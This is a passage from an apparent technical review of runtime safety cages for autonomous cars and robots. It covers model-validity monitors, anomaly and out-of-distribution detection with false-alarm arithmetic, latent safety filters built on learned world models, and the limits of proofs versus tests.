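The vehicle cannot directly observe whether most of these assumptions hold. For example, it has only a sonar estimate of its distance to an obstacle. Ruchkin and colleagues therefore propose that each monitor estimate the probability that its assumption holds, and that these estimates be combined. If all the relevant assumptions hold, the proof applies, so the combined probability is a lower limit on the probability that the vehicle is safe. The limit may be well below the true probability, because a false assumption does not always cause an accident.

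Multiplying the probabilities would be wrong in general, because murky water can blur the sonar image and cause several errors at once. Suppose no obstacle is visible and each of the four relevant assumptions has a 95% chance of holding. The chance that all four hold is 95% if they always fail together, but only 80% if no two ever fail together. If the relationship between the failures is unknown, the chance is only guaranteed to be at least 80%.

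The paper sets out a research plan and reports no test of the combined monitor. It also leaves open what the vehicle should do when confidence falls. The right response depends on the cause. Surfacing might make sense if the sonar has failed, but not if the vehicle no longer responds properly to its controls.

### Updating the model in operation

If the car's cage had measured a deceleration of 4 m/s² during an earlier hard stop and updated its model, it would have rejected the first request to accelerate. The car would then have braked from 20 m/s and stopped 10 m short of the obstacle. Updating the model lets a cage account for wear, damage and changes in load.

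However, the engineers have not verified the updated model. If the cage simulates its backup policy, the general proof still holds, because it applies to any correct model. But the engineers' tests supported the old numbers, so they no longer have evidence that the model is correct. If the cage has an explicit envelope, they also have to recalculate its boundary, because the old boundary came from the old model.

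Woodcock and colleagues describe a similar choice for a farm vehicle whose joints have worn. The operators can lubricate the joints so that the vehicle matches its model again, retune the controller, or recalibrate the model of how the vehicle moves. Recalibration invalidates all the earlier path planning.

The timing of an update matters too. A cage normally has a safe escape because the last command it accepted left one. Suppose the car is at 49.75 m and 21 m/s when the braking deceleration in its model changes from 5 to 4 m/s². The stored plan now ends in a collision that braking cannot prevent. The car left the safe set some time before the update, which only revealed the problem. An update from 4 to 5 m/s² leaves every stored plan valid if the new figure is right, but if it is wrong, the cage will start to accept commands that it should refuse.

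One precaution is to apply updates only while the machine is in its backup set, such as when the car is parked, so that no escape plan depends on the old numbers. Another is to restrict updates to a range that engineers have analysed in advance. The safety certificates for the two trucks in the platooning example work similarly, because they are used to select between distances that engineers have already justified.

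The method that Lützow and colleagues used on the brake has a setting for how much of the old uncertainty to keep, from 1 (all of it) to 0 (none). They chose 0.99 after the software change because they had only one new recording. The updated model covered that recording, and its allowance for torque errors was 2.7 times as wide as before.

Any setting below 1 allows the model to forget. At 0.99, the model is guaranteed to keep only 37% of its original uncertainty ranges after a hundred updates. If all hundred came from dry summer roads, the model might no longer cover the stops on wet roads that engineers had recorded before the car entered service, and its predictions would be overconfident when it next rained.

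If engineers know that the machine has changed but have no new data yet, Lützow and colleagues suggest widening the model by a margin based on judgement and then repeating the safety analysis. They note that this provides no statistical guarantee until new measurements are available.

### Which backup still works?

A failed model check triggers the backup policy, but the proof that this policy is safe may depend on the model that has just failed. Mitsch and Platzer distinguish two cases in their 2018 paper. If the controller proposes a bad command, the cage can discard it before it has any physical effect, so the backup starts from a safe state and the proof still applies. If the physical system has deviated from the model, the cage cannot undo the deviation. In their recovery theorem for this case, the backup starts from the last state that fitted the model, but a real monitor detects the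 deviation only at the next measurement.

The 2016 guarantee therefore requires a limit on how far the real machine can deviate from the model, and a backup strong enough to overcome that deviation. In the water tank, the backup can drain 1 litre per second, so it can cope with an unexpected inflow of 0.5 litres per second if the tank has room for the water that arrives before the next check. It cannot cope with 2 litres per second, even if the monitor detects the inflow immediately.

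A backup is more likely to work if it does not depend on the part of the model that failed. For example, the emergency stop that uses only wheel-speed and steering sensors still works when positioning is lost, but it would not help a car with weak brakes. That car would need another way to slow down or a clear lane to steer into, and the cage would also have to model that manoeuvre.

Mitsch and Platzer promise only a "best-effort" reduction of the risk when no limit on the deviation is available. For the car with weak brakes, full braking cannot prevent the collision, but it reduces the speed at impact from 21 to 6.6 m/s, which removes about 90% of the car's kinetic energy.

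## How are anomalies outside the motion model detected?

A motion model predicts only what will happen to the objects on its list, so it cannot account for a pedestrian whom perception has missed. Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s does not detect a pedestrian until she is 30 m away. Until then, its cage calculates that the car can stop safely, because the list shows an empty road. Once she appears on the list, the car can no longer stop in time, just like the car 30 m from the wall. A model validity monitor would not raise an alarm, since the car moves exactly as the model predicts. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, describe such failures as silent, because the planning software gets no sign that an object is missing.

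The Connected Dependability Cage, developed at Clausthal University of Technology in Germany, uses two monitors to look for these failures. The function monitor works out which behaviour would be safe in the current scene and compares the vehicle's output with it. The anomaly monitor checks whether the scene resembles the training data.

### The safe zone

An interface reduces the raw sensor data to an abstract scene, described in the terms that the safety requirements use, and the function monitor works on that scene.

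In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) used such a monitor on a delivery van. The van must not hit a static obstacle, and it may drive only while its camera images are valid, which the monitor checks by measuring their sharpness.

The system checks for obstacles in a safe zone around the van, which it computes from the current speed and steering angle. The zone is a rectangle when the van drives straight and a segment of a circle when it turns. Its inner part, the clear zone, covers the braking path, and a wider focus zone adds a fixed margin. If lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses, detects an obstacle in the zone, the van makes an emergency stop.

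The zone grows quickly with speed. Braking at 5 m/s², a vehicle needs 0.2 m to stop from 5 km/h and 3.1 m from 20 km/h.

### Handover to a remote operator

A separate component selects one of five driving modes.

| Mode | Who is responsible | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fully autonomous | Software | The wider focus zone must be clear |
| Limited autonomous | Software and remote operator | Lower speed, smaller zone |
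| Remote manual | Remote operator | The operator drives from a control centre |
| In-place manual | Driver in the vehicle | The driver takes over |
| Emergency stop | Safety driver, usually remote | The vehicle brakes |

The cage is latched, so the van never releases an emergency stop by itself. The operator looks at the lidar points, the camera images and the safe zone, then chooses another mode. In one planned scenario, the road narrows and its edges fall inside the zone, so the van stops. The operator switches to limited autonomous driving, which shrinks the zone enough for the van to pass. In another, children run into the road after a ball, and the operator waits until they have left.

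### Tests with a delivery van

The project ran from October 2018 to June 2021. The team tested parts of the delivery route with a model car in a laboratory and then with a full-size electric van on a test track in Braunschweig. They drove the van towards a static obstacle at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the zone and the lidar processing so that the van stopped at least 1 m short. After they filtered out noise in the lidar data, the van also drove several laps without stopping unnecessarily. To test the image check, they hung a cloth in front of the camera.

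These tests show that the mechanism works at low speed, but the team tuned the settings on the same kind of run they report. The obstacles did not move, and the filter did not always separate the ground from real objects. The project did not build the anomaly monitor.

### When two perception models disagree

In the 2026 version, Aslam and colleagues use the function monitor to check perception instead of the whole driving system. Several AI models, working from different sensors, each produce a list of objects. The monitor then takes four steps:

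1. It computes the safe zone.
2. It discards every object outside the zone.
3. It matches the remaining objects across the lists and compares their class, distance and size.
4. It raises a safety flag if the differences exceed limits taken from a hazard analysis.

The second step prevents many false alarms. Lidar generally has a longer range and a wider view than a camera, so without this step the lists would often disagree about distant objects.

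After a flag, a voter excludes any model that disagrees with the majority, and the software merges the lists from the remaining models. This works only if the majority is right. If one of three models detects a pedestrian and the other two miss her, the voter could exclude the only correct model.

The test car, a Volkswagen ID.3, had only two models, one using a camera and the other using lidar, so a majority vote could not settle a disagreement between them. In a parking lot, the team placed a box with a poster of a car on it in the vehicle's path. The camera model classified the poster as a truck, while the lidar model did not identify a vehicle. When the poster entered the safe zone, the ID.3 made an emergency stop. Stopping was sensible because the box was in the way, but the disagreement alone was not enough to determine which model was correct.

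If both models miss a pedestrian, their lists agree and the function monitor flags nothing. The anomaly monitor might still detect something unusual about the scene.

### A person lying in the road

The anomaly monitor can use an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress ordinary images and rebuild them. It tends to rebuild unfamiliar things badly, so a large difference between an image and its rebuilt version suggests an anomaly. A familiar object can also be anomalous if it behaves in an unfamiliar way. Aslam and colleagues give the example of a cyclist doing a wheelie when the training data include bicycles but no wheelies.

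After an alarm, the system is designed to switch to the fallback perception, which doesn't use AI. The fallback groups nearby lidar points into clusters and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. It provides less detail, but its rules are fixed and engineers can verify them. The car can then continue under restrictions or make a minimal risk manoeuvre.

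In the second parking-lot test, a person lay in the path of the ID.3. The training data contained no pedestrians in that position. The monitor flagged the person as an anomaly, and the car made an emergency stop and recorded the scene. After the team retrained the perception model on the recording, the model recognised the person as a pedestrian, and the cage no longer raised a flag or stopped the car.

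Aslam and colleagues describe the assessment as qualitative, so its two staged scenes do not provide a rate of missed hazards or false alarms. They tested each monitor separately and had not yet validated the automatic switch to the fallback. It is unclear how well the fallback's simple shapes would fit someone lying down.

### Does "no longer anomalous" mean "handled safely"?

Once retraining had removed the alarm, the person's safety depended on the primary controller. The paper reports that the retrained model recognised the person, but does not report whether the car then braked for them. It also reports no tests with other people, clothes, lighting or roads. If the model recognises people lying down only some of the time, removing the alarm could make the car less safe than before the retraining.

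Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) explain in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* why a model can get a familiar input wrong.

| | Model is right | Model is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | The monitor accepts a good result | The monitor accepts a dangerous error |
| **Unfamiliar input** | The monitor rejects a good result | The monitor prevents an error |

They argue that engineers should judge a monitor by how many of the model's errors it catches, not by how well it recognises unfamiliar data. The model's confidence is not a reliable guide to its errors either. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) points out that an image can look valid and produce a confident answer even when the internal features the model relies on are absent.

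### How well does out-of-distribution detection work?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising unfamiliar inputs. Engineers compute a score for each training example, for instance from its brightness, the neural network's internal activity or the error of an autoencoder, and set a threshold that most ordinary examples stay within. During operation, the monitor scores each new input the same way and rejects those beyond the threshold.

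*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested three monitors on a network that locates the runway in landing images. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the 2,212 test images. The figures below are shares of all the images.

| What the monitor checks | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct results rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
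| The aircraft's position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% |
| Brightness and other image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% |
| The network's internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% |
| All three together | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% |

The monitors complement each other, since together they caught more than twice as many errors as any one of them. But they still caught only 48% of the errors, and they rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. Dario and colleagues conclude that a system with these monitors would not be available often enough for safety-critical use.

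Results from driving are similar. Yatbaz and colleagues built a monitor that reads the internal activity of a lidar object detector over several frames, and tested it on recorded city driving. The detector missed at least one road user in 15.25% of frames. When the monitor was set to catch 95% of those frames, it also flagged 75.9% of the frames without a miss. That fell to 23.9% when it was set to catch only half of the frames with a miss.

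In *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026) looked for errors in the recorded movements of other road users. They created the anomalies by adding about 5 m/s to an object's speed at one moment. Their monitor detected 52.9% of these at a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 23.4% at a rate of 1%.

The same difficulty appears in robotics. *RAPT* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, found that several existing detectors distinguished normal from abnormal behaviour reasonably well overall, but performed poorly when false alarms were limited to 0.5% of episodes.

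### Why most alarms can be false

In the test by Fertig and colleagues, half of the objects were anomalous, so about 91% of the alarms at the 5% setting would be correct. Real anomalies are much rarer. If they affected one object in 1,000, a monitor that checked 100,000 objects would encounter about 100 anomalies.

| | Anomalous | Normal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Objects | 100 | 99,900 |
| Alarms | 53 | 4,995 |

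Only 53 of the 5,048 alarms, about 1%, are correct, because there are now so many normal objects that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms. The monitor itself is no worse than before. The stricter 1% setting would give 23 correct alarms and 999 false ones, and would miss three-quarters of the anomalies. For half of the alarms to be correct at the original detection rate, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.05%.

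The harm a false alarm does depends on what the alarm triggers. Fertig and colleagues only record anomalies for later analysis, so a false alarm wastes an analyst's time. A cage that made an emergency stop at every alarm would be unusable, and people would be tempted to switch it off, as with nuisance activations in aircraft.

Waiting for more evidence can reduce false alarms, but it delays detection. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) therefore evaluates a monitor by both its detection delay and the average time before a false alarm. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels 10 m during each extra half second of delay.

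Another approach raises an alarm only when the perception error is large enough to matter. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a controller that tolerates perception errors up to a fixed bound and an out-of-distribution detector that predicts when errors will exceed it. This connects the detector to the motion model, because an unfamiliar scene is acceptable if the car can still measure distances accurately enough to stop. The guarantee is still limited by the detector, and the paper cites a proof that reliable out-of-distribution detection cannot be learned in several settings.

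### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is a single fault that disables several components at once, such as a controller and the cage meant to check it. Such a failure can remove most of the benefit of several perception models.

Suppose each of three models misses a pedestrian in 1% of scenes. If the misses are independent, at least two models miss her in only about 0.03% of scenes. If half of each model's misses have a shared cause, such as glare, all three miss her in 0.5% of scenes, about 17 times as often.

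In the runway experiment, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images under the heaviest noise, and the monitor that used the network's internal values caught only 6% of those errors. The noise had also affected those values. The monitor that measured image properties caught every error, but only by rejecting every image.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), used on public roads, is a camera-based driver-assistance system that requires an attentive driver. In March 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA, 2026) upgraded an investigation into whether FSD fails to detect when glare or airborne particles impair its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, FSD did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. In further crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

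FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system*, citing Reuters, reports nine possibly linked incidents, one of them fatal, and six more under review. It adds that Tesla introduced its check for degraded cameras when it stopped using radar. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) shows that the investigation was still open on 2 July, so these concerns have not been established as defects.

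A second type of sensor helps, because glare that blinds a camera usually leaves lidar working. But two models with different sensors are still not fully independent, because both might miss a person lying down if neither model's training data included one. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise lists shared data as a reason why components can fail together in systems that combine prediction with control or evaluation.

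The ID.3 also had some shared inputs. Its anomaly monitor used only the camera, and one satellite-navigation sensor supplied both the speed and steering angle for the safe zone. If that sensor reported 5 m/s when the car was moving at 10 m/s, the calculated braking distance at 5 m/s² would be 2.5 m instead of 10 m. The function monitor might then discard a pedestrian whom the car could no longer avoid, even if both perception models had detected her.

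A remote operator also depends on the vehicle's sensors. In one delivery-van scenario, leaves cover the front camera and the van stops. The operator can recognise the leaves in the image but has to ask the postman to remove them.

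## Can a learned model serve as the simulator?

The simulations described so far use equations of motion, or at least quantities that engineers can name, such as distance and speed. For a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets, it would be extremely hard to write equations for how the bag crumples and the sweets slide, and a camera cannot see where the sweets are inside the bag. Some researchers therefore build safety cages on world models, which are neural networks that learn from recordings how a scene changes when the machine acts.

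### How a world model makes predictions

A world model has two main parts. An encoder compresses camera images and other sensor readings into a list of numbers called the latent state. A transition model predicts the next latent state from the current one and a proposed command. Feeding each prediction back into the transition model produces a longer sequence of states, which researchers call "imagined" because the robot has not moved.

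Training, rather than an engineer, determines what the latent state contains, and it may discard something important. In an October 2026 review of 163 works, Wang and colleagues point out that two situations can be equivalent for predicting success at a task but differ in a detail that decides which action is safe. They also note that a physics simulator may come with explicit conditions for when it is valid. The validity of a learned simulator depends instead on its training data and how well it generalises from them.

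### Running a cage on imagined outcomes

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, introduced a cage of this kind, the latent safety filter. They prepare it in three steps:

1. They record the robot acting well, badly and at random, and train the world model on the recordings.
2. They label the images that show a failure, such as sweets on the table. A classifier learns to give each latent state z a score ℓ(z), which is negative for a failure.
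3. A reinforcement learning program practises inside the world model, where a spill costs nothing. It learns a recovery policy and a value function V(z), which is negative if failure has become unavoidable.

The value function approximates the solution of

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state and the maximum is over all available actions. Suppose the bag is tilting but nothing has fallen out, so ℓ is 0.6. If even the best action leads to a state with a value of −0.2, then V is −0.2, and the robot will spill the sweets whatever it does. This is the same problem as the car 30 m from the wall.

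During operation, the encoder computes the current latent state, and the transition model predicts the state the proposed command would lead to. If the value of that predicted state is above a small margin, the system executes the command. Otherwise, the recovery policy acts.

The cage built by Nakamura and colleagues predicts a single step and relies on the value function for everything after it, whereas the backup-based cages that Kim and colleagues compared simulate a whole recovery from known equations. Predicting only one step makes the check quick, but the cage never tests whether the particular recovery would work. The encoder, transition model, classifier, value function and recovery policy are all learned, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their implementation has no formal assurances.

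### Lifting a bag of sweets

For the real robot arm, the team recorded 1,300 sequences: 1,000 random movements, 150 successful lifts and 150 spills. They then trained a deliberately bad controller to imitate people lifting the bag by its closed end. The people had been able to do this safely only because the team had sealed the opening.

This controller spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs with a normal open bag and in 4 of 15 with the cage. Three of those four spills involved only one sweet. With so few runs, the true spill rate with the cage could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 55%. A good controller spilled one sweet in total, with or without the cage, so the improvement did not come from blocking every lift.

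The best argument for learned models is that people can recognise a spill in a picture without anyone having to describe the spill as an inequality or model the bag.

The cage also worked with Skittles bags in new colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of plain and peanut M&M's. Those bags are stiffer, and the team suspects that the encoder encoded them as similar to the Skittles bags, while the transition model had not learned how they move.

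Adding a safety rule normally requires training a new value function. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this by training one filter for many possible rules, so a user can specify what to avoid with an image. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) applies the method to obstacle avoidance on a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot, with the filter running on a graphics processor outside the robot.

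### Treating uncertainty as a failure

World models can make absurd predictions where they have little data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car whose training data never showed it entering a forbidden area. The model predicted that a car driving into the area would jump to a safe place. A value function trained on such predictions would rate the manoeuvre as safe.

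One safeguard is an ensemble, a group of networks that all predict the next latent state. Their predictions tend to differ more where the networks have less training data. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the cage treats the predicted state as a failure. The recovery policy also learns to avoid such states.

In one simulated task, a robot arm had to pull out the middle block of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. The team ran each version from 1,000 starting positions.

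| | Failed | Ran out of time | Commands overridden |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No cage | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent safety filter | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Filter with ensemble | 20% | 8% | 38% |

The results also depended on the primary controller. When the controller was trained by imitation, the plain filter raised the failure rate from 44% to 51%. The ensemble version reduced it to 15%, but 28% of runs timed out, compared with 4% without a cage.

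The team then tested a real robot arm playing Jenga, a game in which players remove blocks from a tower. They replayed 50 recorded command sequences that had toppled the tower. It fell again in 82% of replays with the plain filter and in 8% with the ensemble version. Because the commands were recorded, the test shows that the cage can prevent a collapse, but not whether a player could finish the game while using it.

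If the networks disagree even about the recovery action, the robot halts and a person has to help.

Seo and colleagues set the threshold with a statistical guarantee that limits how often familiar situations trigger a false alarm, but not how many dangerous predictions the cage accepts.

### When the networks agree on a wrong answer

The members of an ensemble can agree on a wrong prediction, because they learn from the same data and can make the same mistake. Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, studied a widely used type of world model on four simulated control tasks. Disagreement between the networks was a good indicator of the error in a single predicted step. Over long imagined sequences, however, the predictions tended to drift back towards familiar states, where the networks agreed again even though their predictions no longer matched what would really have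 happened.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) found a similar failure with a simulated car. On a slippery patch, the car moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The ensemble's disagreement hardly changed, and the car hit an obstacle.

Their own cage measures the error directly, much as a model validity monitor does, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the next image. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next prediction, then searches within that radius for the state with the lowest value. If that value is too low, the recovery policy takes over. On the slippery patch, the error rose sharply and the cage steered the car away in time. But like such a monitor, the cage may miss prediction errors for a recovery that the robot has not yet tried.

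Cao and Bansal also tested a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. They replayed 20 successful and 20 failed throws in each of three conditions with each of four cages, for a total of 480 runs. When the camera images were ten steps (two-thirds of a second) old, their cage rescued twice as many failed throws as the best of the other three. When the arm jerked the tomato out of the pan, the ensemble cage also did well. Their cage's check took 40 ms on a powerful graphics processor, more than twice as long as the others but within the 67 ms available.

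### Error bounds with a stated probability

Conformal prediction puts a calibrated bound on such errors. Engineers hold back some recordings from training, measure the model's error on each, and choose a bound that covers, say, 95% of the errors, with a small correction for the sample size. A new error then falls within the bound with at least 95% probability, provided it comes from the same mix of situations as the recordings, a condition called exchangeability.

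*Pixels to Proofs* (Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2026) uses these bounds to compute reachable sets for a world model. It divides the permitted risk equally among the predicted steps. For a total risk of 5% over 20 steps, each step may have a risk of only 0.25%, and the bound is infinite unless there are at least 399 held-back examples.

The planner must keep the whole reachable set close to the training data and inside the region that a learned classifier rates as safe. If the assumptions hold, the real latent states stay inside the reachable set with at least the stated probability. The safety guarantee also depends on how accurately the classifier identifies safe states, so the team calibrates the classifier too. This system plans its own path instead of checking another controller's commands. Nath and colleagues report that, in tests that included real hardware, it was safer and reached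 more goals than the methods they compared it with.

Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius their cage allows for, but the limit is weak. With the settings they used for the tomato, the theorem guarantees, with 75% probability, only that the error exceeds the radius in at most 56% of the steps in a ten-second run. The theorem also doesn't limit how often tomatoes spill, so the case for their method rests on the experiments.

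### Sharing the controller's blind spot

A cage that reads the primary controller's latent state cannot react to anything the encoder has left out. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) tested this with a simulated ball in a maze. A planner pushed the ball towards a goal, and the cage could brake it before it hit a wall or a block. The block was visible only in the camera images.

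The team compared three cages. One used the planner's latent state, one used a world model trained to predict safety as well as motion, and one had a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. They calibrated each cage to accept about 2% of hazardous actions by computing its danger scores for 598 held-out hazards and setting the threshold at the 11th lowest score.

| What the cage reads | Hazards accepted | Block hazards accepted | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
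| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Planner's latent state | 1.8% | 15.3% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Jointly trained latent state | 2.1% | 11.6% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 16.1% | 72% |

All three met the 2% target to within sampling error, yet the first accepted 15% of the hazards that the block caused. The block caused only a small share of all hazards, so this failure is not apparent in the overall figure. An engineer who looked only at the calibrated bound would not know that the cage could not detect the block.

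The team confirmed the cause with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position. In each pair, the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The cage that read the planner's latent state always made the same decision for both scenes, and in 116 pairs it accepted the action in both. The cage with the separate encoder made the right decision for both scenes in 86% of pairs.

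Without a cage, the planner also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all runs ended at a wall and 11% at the block. The cage with the separate encoder reduced these figures to 6% and 1%. The other two cages kept wall collisions to 1% or less, but they often stopped the ball before it reached its goal. A separate encoder can recover only what the first encoder discarded, so it would not help if glare hid the block from the camera.

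The 2% bound also applies only to random actions like those in the recordings, whereas a planner searches for actions that look good. Wang and colleagues warn that such a search can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so the cage may misjudge hazards more often in a planner's proposals than in the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the bound to a planner's actions for future work.

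## Which parts have been proved, and which only tested?

"Verified" can refer to at least six claims about a safety cage, which need different kinds of evidence. For example, the maze cage that could not detect the block still met its 2% target, so an engineer could call it verified.

| Claim | Possible evidence | What a failure looks like |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The decision logic is correct | Proof on paper, machine-checked proof, model checking | A reversed inequality releases the brakes near the edge of the safe set |
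| The model fits reality | Recordings, hardware tests, checks during operation | The car brakes at 4 m/s², but the model assumes 5 |
| The code implements the logic | Proof about the compiled program, software tests | A large number overflows and becomes negative |
| The check finishes in time | Bound on the longest running time, measurements, a timer with a fallback | The refusal comes after the last moment to brake |
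| The inputs are right | Sensor tests, comparison between sensors | A pedestrian is missing from the list of objects |
| The whole system prevents accidents | Simulation, trials, service record | The cage works as specified, but the car drifts into the next lane |

Mathematical proof can establish whether the logic is correct and whether the code implements it. Tests can support the claim that the model and the inputs are right, but they can't prove it, because that depends on the physical world. To show with 95% confidence that the whole system has less than one accident per billion hours, a fleet would need to run for about three billion hours without an accident.

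Hobbs and colleagues describe assume-guarantee reasoning, a way to combine these kinds of evidence. Each component has a guarantee about its output that holds if certain assumptions about its input are true. Suppose a car's radar is guaranteed to measure distances to within 1 m. Given that accuracy, the simulation is guaranteed to predict the stopping point to within 3 m, and the switch keeps 3 m in reserve to allow for that error. Engineers can then verify one part at a time. But if the radar is accurate to 1 m only in dry weather, the car can still hit an obstacle in the rain, even though the proofs about the simulation and the switch are correct.

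### Who checks the checker?

Hobbs and colleagues ask how a run-time assurance system can itself be checked. The usual answer is to keep its switching logic simple and prove it correct, because a second cage added to check the first would also need checking.

Most of the theorems about shielding, gatekeeper and Black-Box Simplex were proved by hand. They cover every machine that meets their assumptions, but people make mistakes. For example, the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues contains a reversed inequality, and the Black-Box Simplex test for crossing paths misses one robot catching up with another. A theorem prover reduces the risk of such mistakes because it rejects any step that does not follow from its rules.

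*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, November 2026) uses the theorem prover Lean 4 to prove properties of a monitor that supervises a robot working beside a person. The monitor compares distance, speed and contact force with fixed thresholds and assigns one of four risk levels. It then chooses the mildest action allowed at that level, from carrying on to an emergency stop. Lean is also a programming language, so the proofs apply to the program that runs rather than a separate model of it. They show, among other things, that the monitor never lets the robot continue when the risk level forbids it.

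The proof does not cover the thresholds or the sensors. If an engineer entered a stopping distance of 5 cm instead of 50 cm, every theorem would still hold, but the robot could hit someone. Hobbs and colleagues quote a source that calls specification "difficult, unglamorous, and arguably the biggest bottleneck" in verifying autonomous systems.

### The Asmeta highway enforcer

Model checking is more automatic than theorem proving, but it can also prove less than it seems to. Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues, in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*, put a cage around neural networks that drove on a simulated highway. They wrote its rules in Asmeta, a set of tools for models that a computer can both analyse and execute. The basic rules are:

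- If the gap to the vehicle ahead is no more than the RSS distance, slow down.
- If the gap is well above the RSS distance, speed up.
- If there are several lanes and the lane to the right is free, move into it.

The model checker could not prove the team's first set of properties, which used temporal logic. The team restated them as invariants, and the checker proved those. One invariant is that whenever the gap is at or below the RSS distance, the next action is "slower".

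This invariant almost repeats the first rule. It confirms that the rules do not interfere with each other, but not that slowing down prevents a collision, which depends on the RSS formula and on how hard the car brakes on the command "slower".

The lane rule has a gap that this kind of proof would not reveal. The rule counts the right lane as free if the car would have no vehicle ahead of it there, and the cage receives data only on the four nearest vehicles in front. A faster car approaching from behind in that lane would therefore not prevent the manoeuvre.

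The team tested two kinds of network, one trained to drive fast without crashing and an "adversarial" one rewarded for collisions. Each run lasted up to 100 simulated seconds.

| Road | Network | Crashes without the cage | Crashes with the cage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One lane | Ordinary | 0 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| One lane | Adversarial | 100 of 100 | 0 of 300 |
| Three lanes | Ordinary | 10 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
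| Three lanes | Adversarial | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

The cage almost eliminated crashes, even with a controller meant to cause them. But 200 of the 210 crashes without the cage came from that controller, so the totals are much weaker evidence of the cage's benefit for an ordinary controller.

Bombarda and colleagues traced the one crash with the cage to the cage's inputs and timing. Four vehicles in other lanes had filled the list of nearest vehicles, so the cage detected the one ahead in its own lane too late. The cage was making one decision per second. At two decisions per second, the same set-up had no crashes in 50 runs, or in 50 more that the team added. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because a cage that crashed in 2% of runs would still have about a 13% chance of completing 100 runs without a crash.

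Crash counts also don't show whether a caged car can still make progress. A stricter version of the first rule used the worst-case RSS distance. With the ordinary network on a single lane, the car never crashed, but it covered only about 80 m in 100 seconds, compared with almost 1 km without the cage. The cage made the car fall back until no vehicle was in range, and the network then slowed the car to a stop without the cage intervening.

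On average, the cage added at most 6.07 seconds of computing time per run, or about 30 milliseconds per decision. That was easily fast enough for the simulation, but an average does not guarantee a maximum delay.

### Acting between two samples

The Asmeta cage can change a command only when it makes a decision, so if a car gets too close just afterwards, the cage can't respond until its next decision. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties*, from June 2026, describes a method that can also act between decisions. It models the driving modes as a hybrid automaton, with equations for the motion in each mode.

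In the worked example, a faulty cruise control issues one command per second. The car ahead drives at a constant 50 km/h, and the gap must stay above 10 m. The enforcer allows acceleration only while the gap is about 100 m or more.

| Time | Gap | What the enforcer does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 s | 98.9 m | Delays a command to accelerate |
| 1.29 s | 100.0 m | Carries out the delayed command |
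| 5.22 s | 100.0 m | Inserts a command to hold the speed |
| 9.00 s | 79.2 m | Suppresses a command to accelerate |
| 10.67 s | 70.0 m | Inserts a command to slow down |

If the enforcer had waited until the sixth second instead of acting at 5.22 s, the car would have gained another 2.3 m/s. Shielding would address this at the fifth second by checking the whole interval until the next decision and, if necessary, blocking acceleration entirely. The hybrid-automaton method allows slightly more acceleration, but it needs a computer that can act at the right moment between decisions.

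The paper sketches a proof that the enforcer works whenever a rule is "enforceable", meaning that every acceptable state has an action leading to another acceptable state. As printed, this condition seems too weak. Doing nothing counts as an action and leaves the state unchanged, so every acceptable state meets the condition. For example, a car 11 m behind its leader and closing at 20 m/s would meet it, although the car could not keep the gap above 10 m. The condition presumably needs to require that the machine can stay in acceptable states over time. In the cruise-control example, the team derived each mode's limits from a braking curve, which may avoid the problem there.

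The method applies only to classes of hybrid automata for which a computer can always determine which states are reachable. The evaluation consisted of one simulated sequence of 16 commands, and the enforcer took 4.67 milliseconds per command on average. The paper leaves tests on hardware and with noisy sensors to future work.

### From the proof to the machine code

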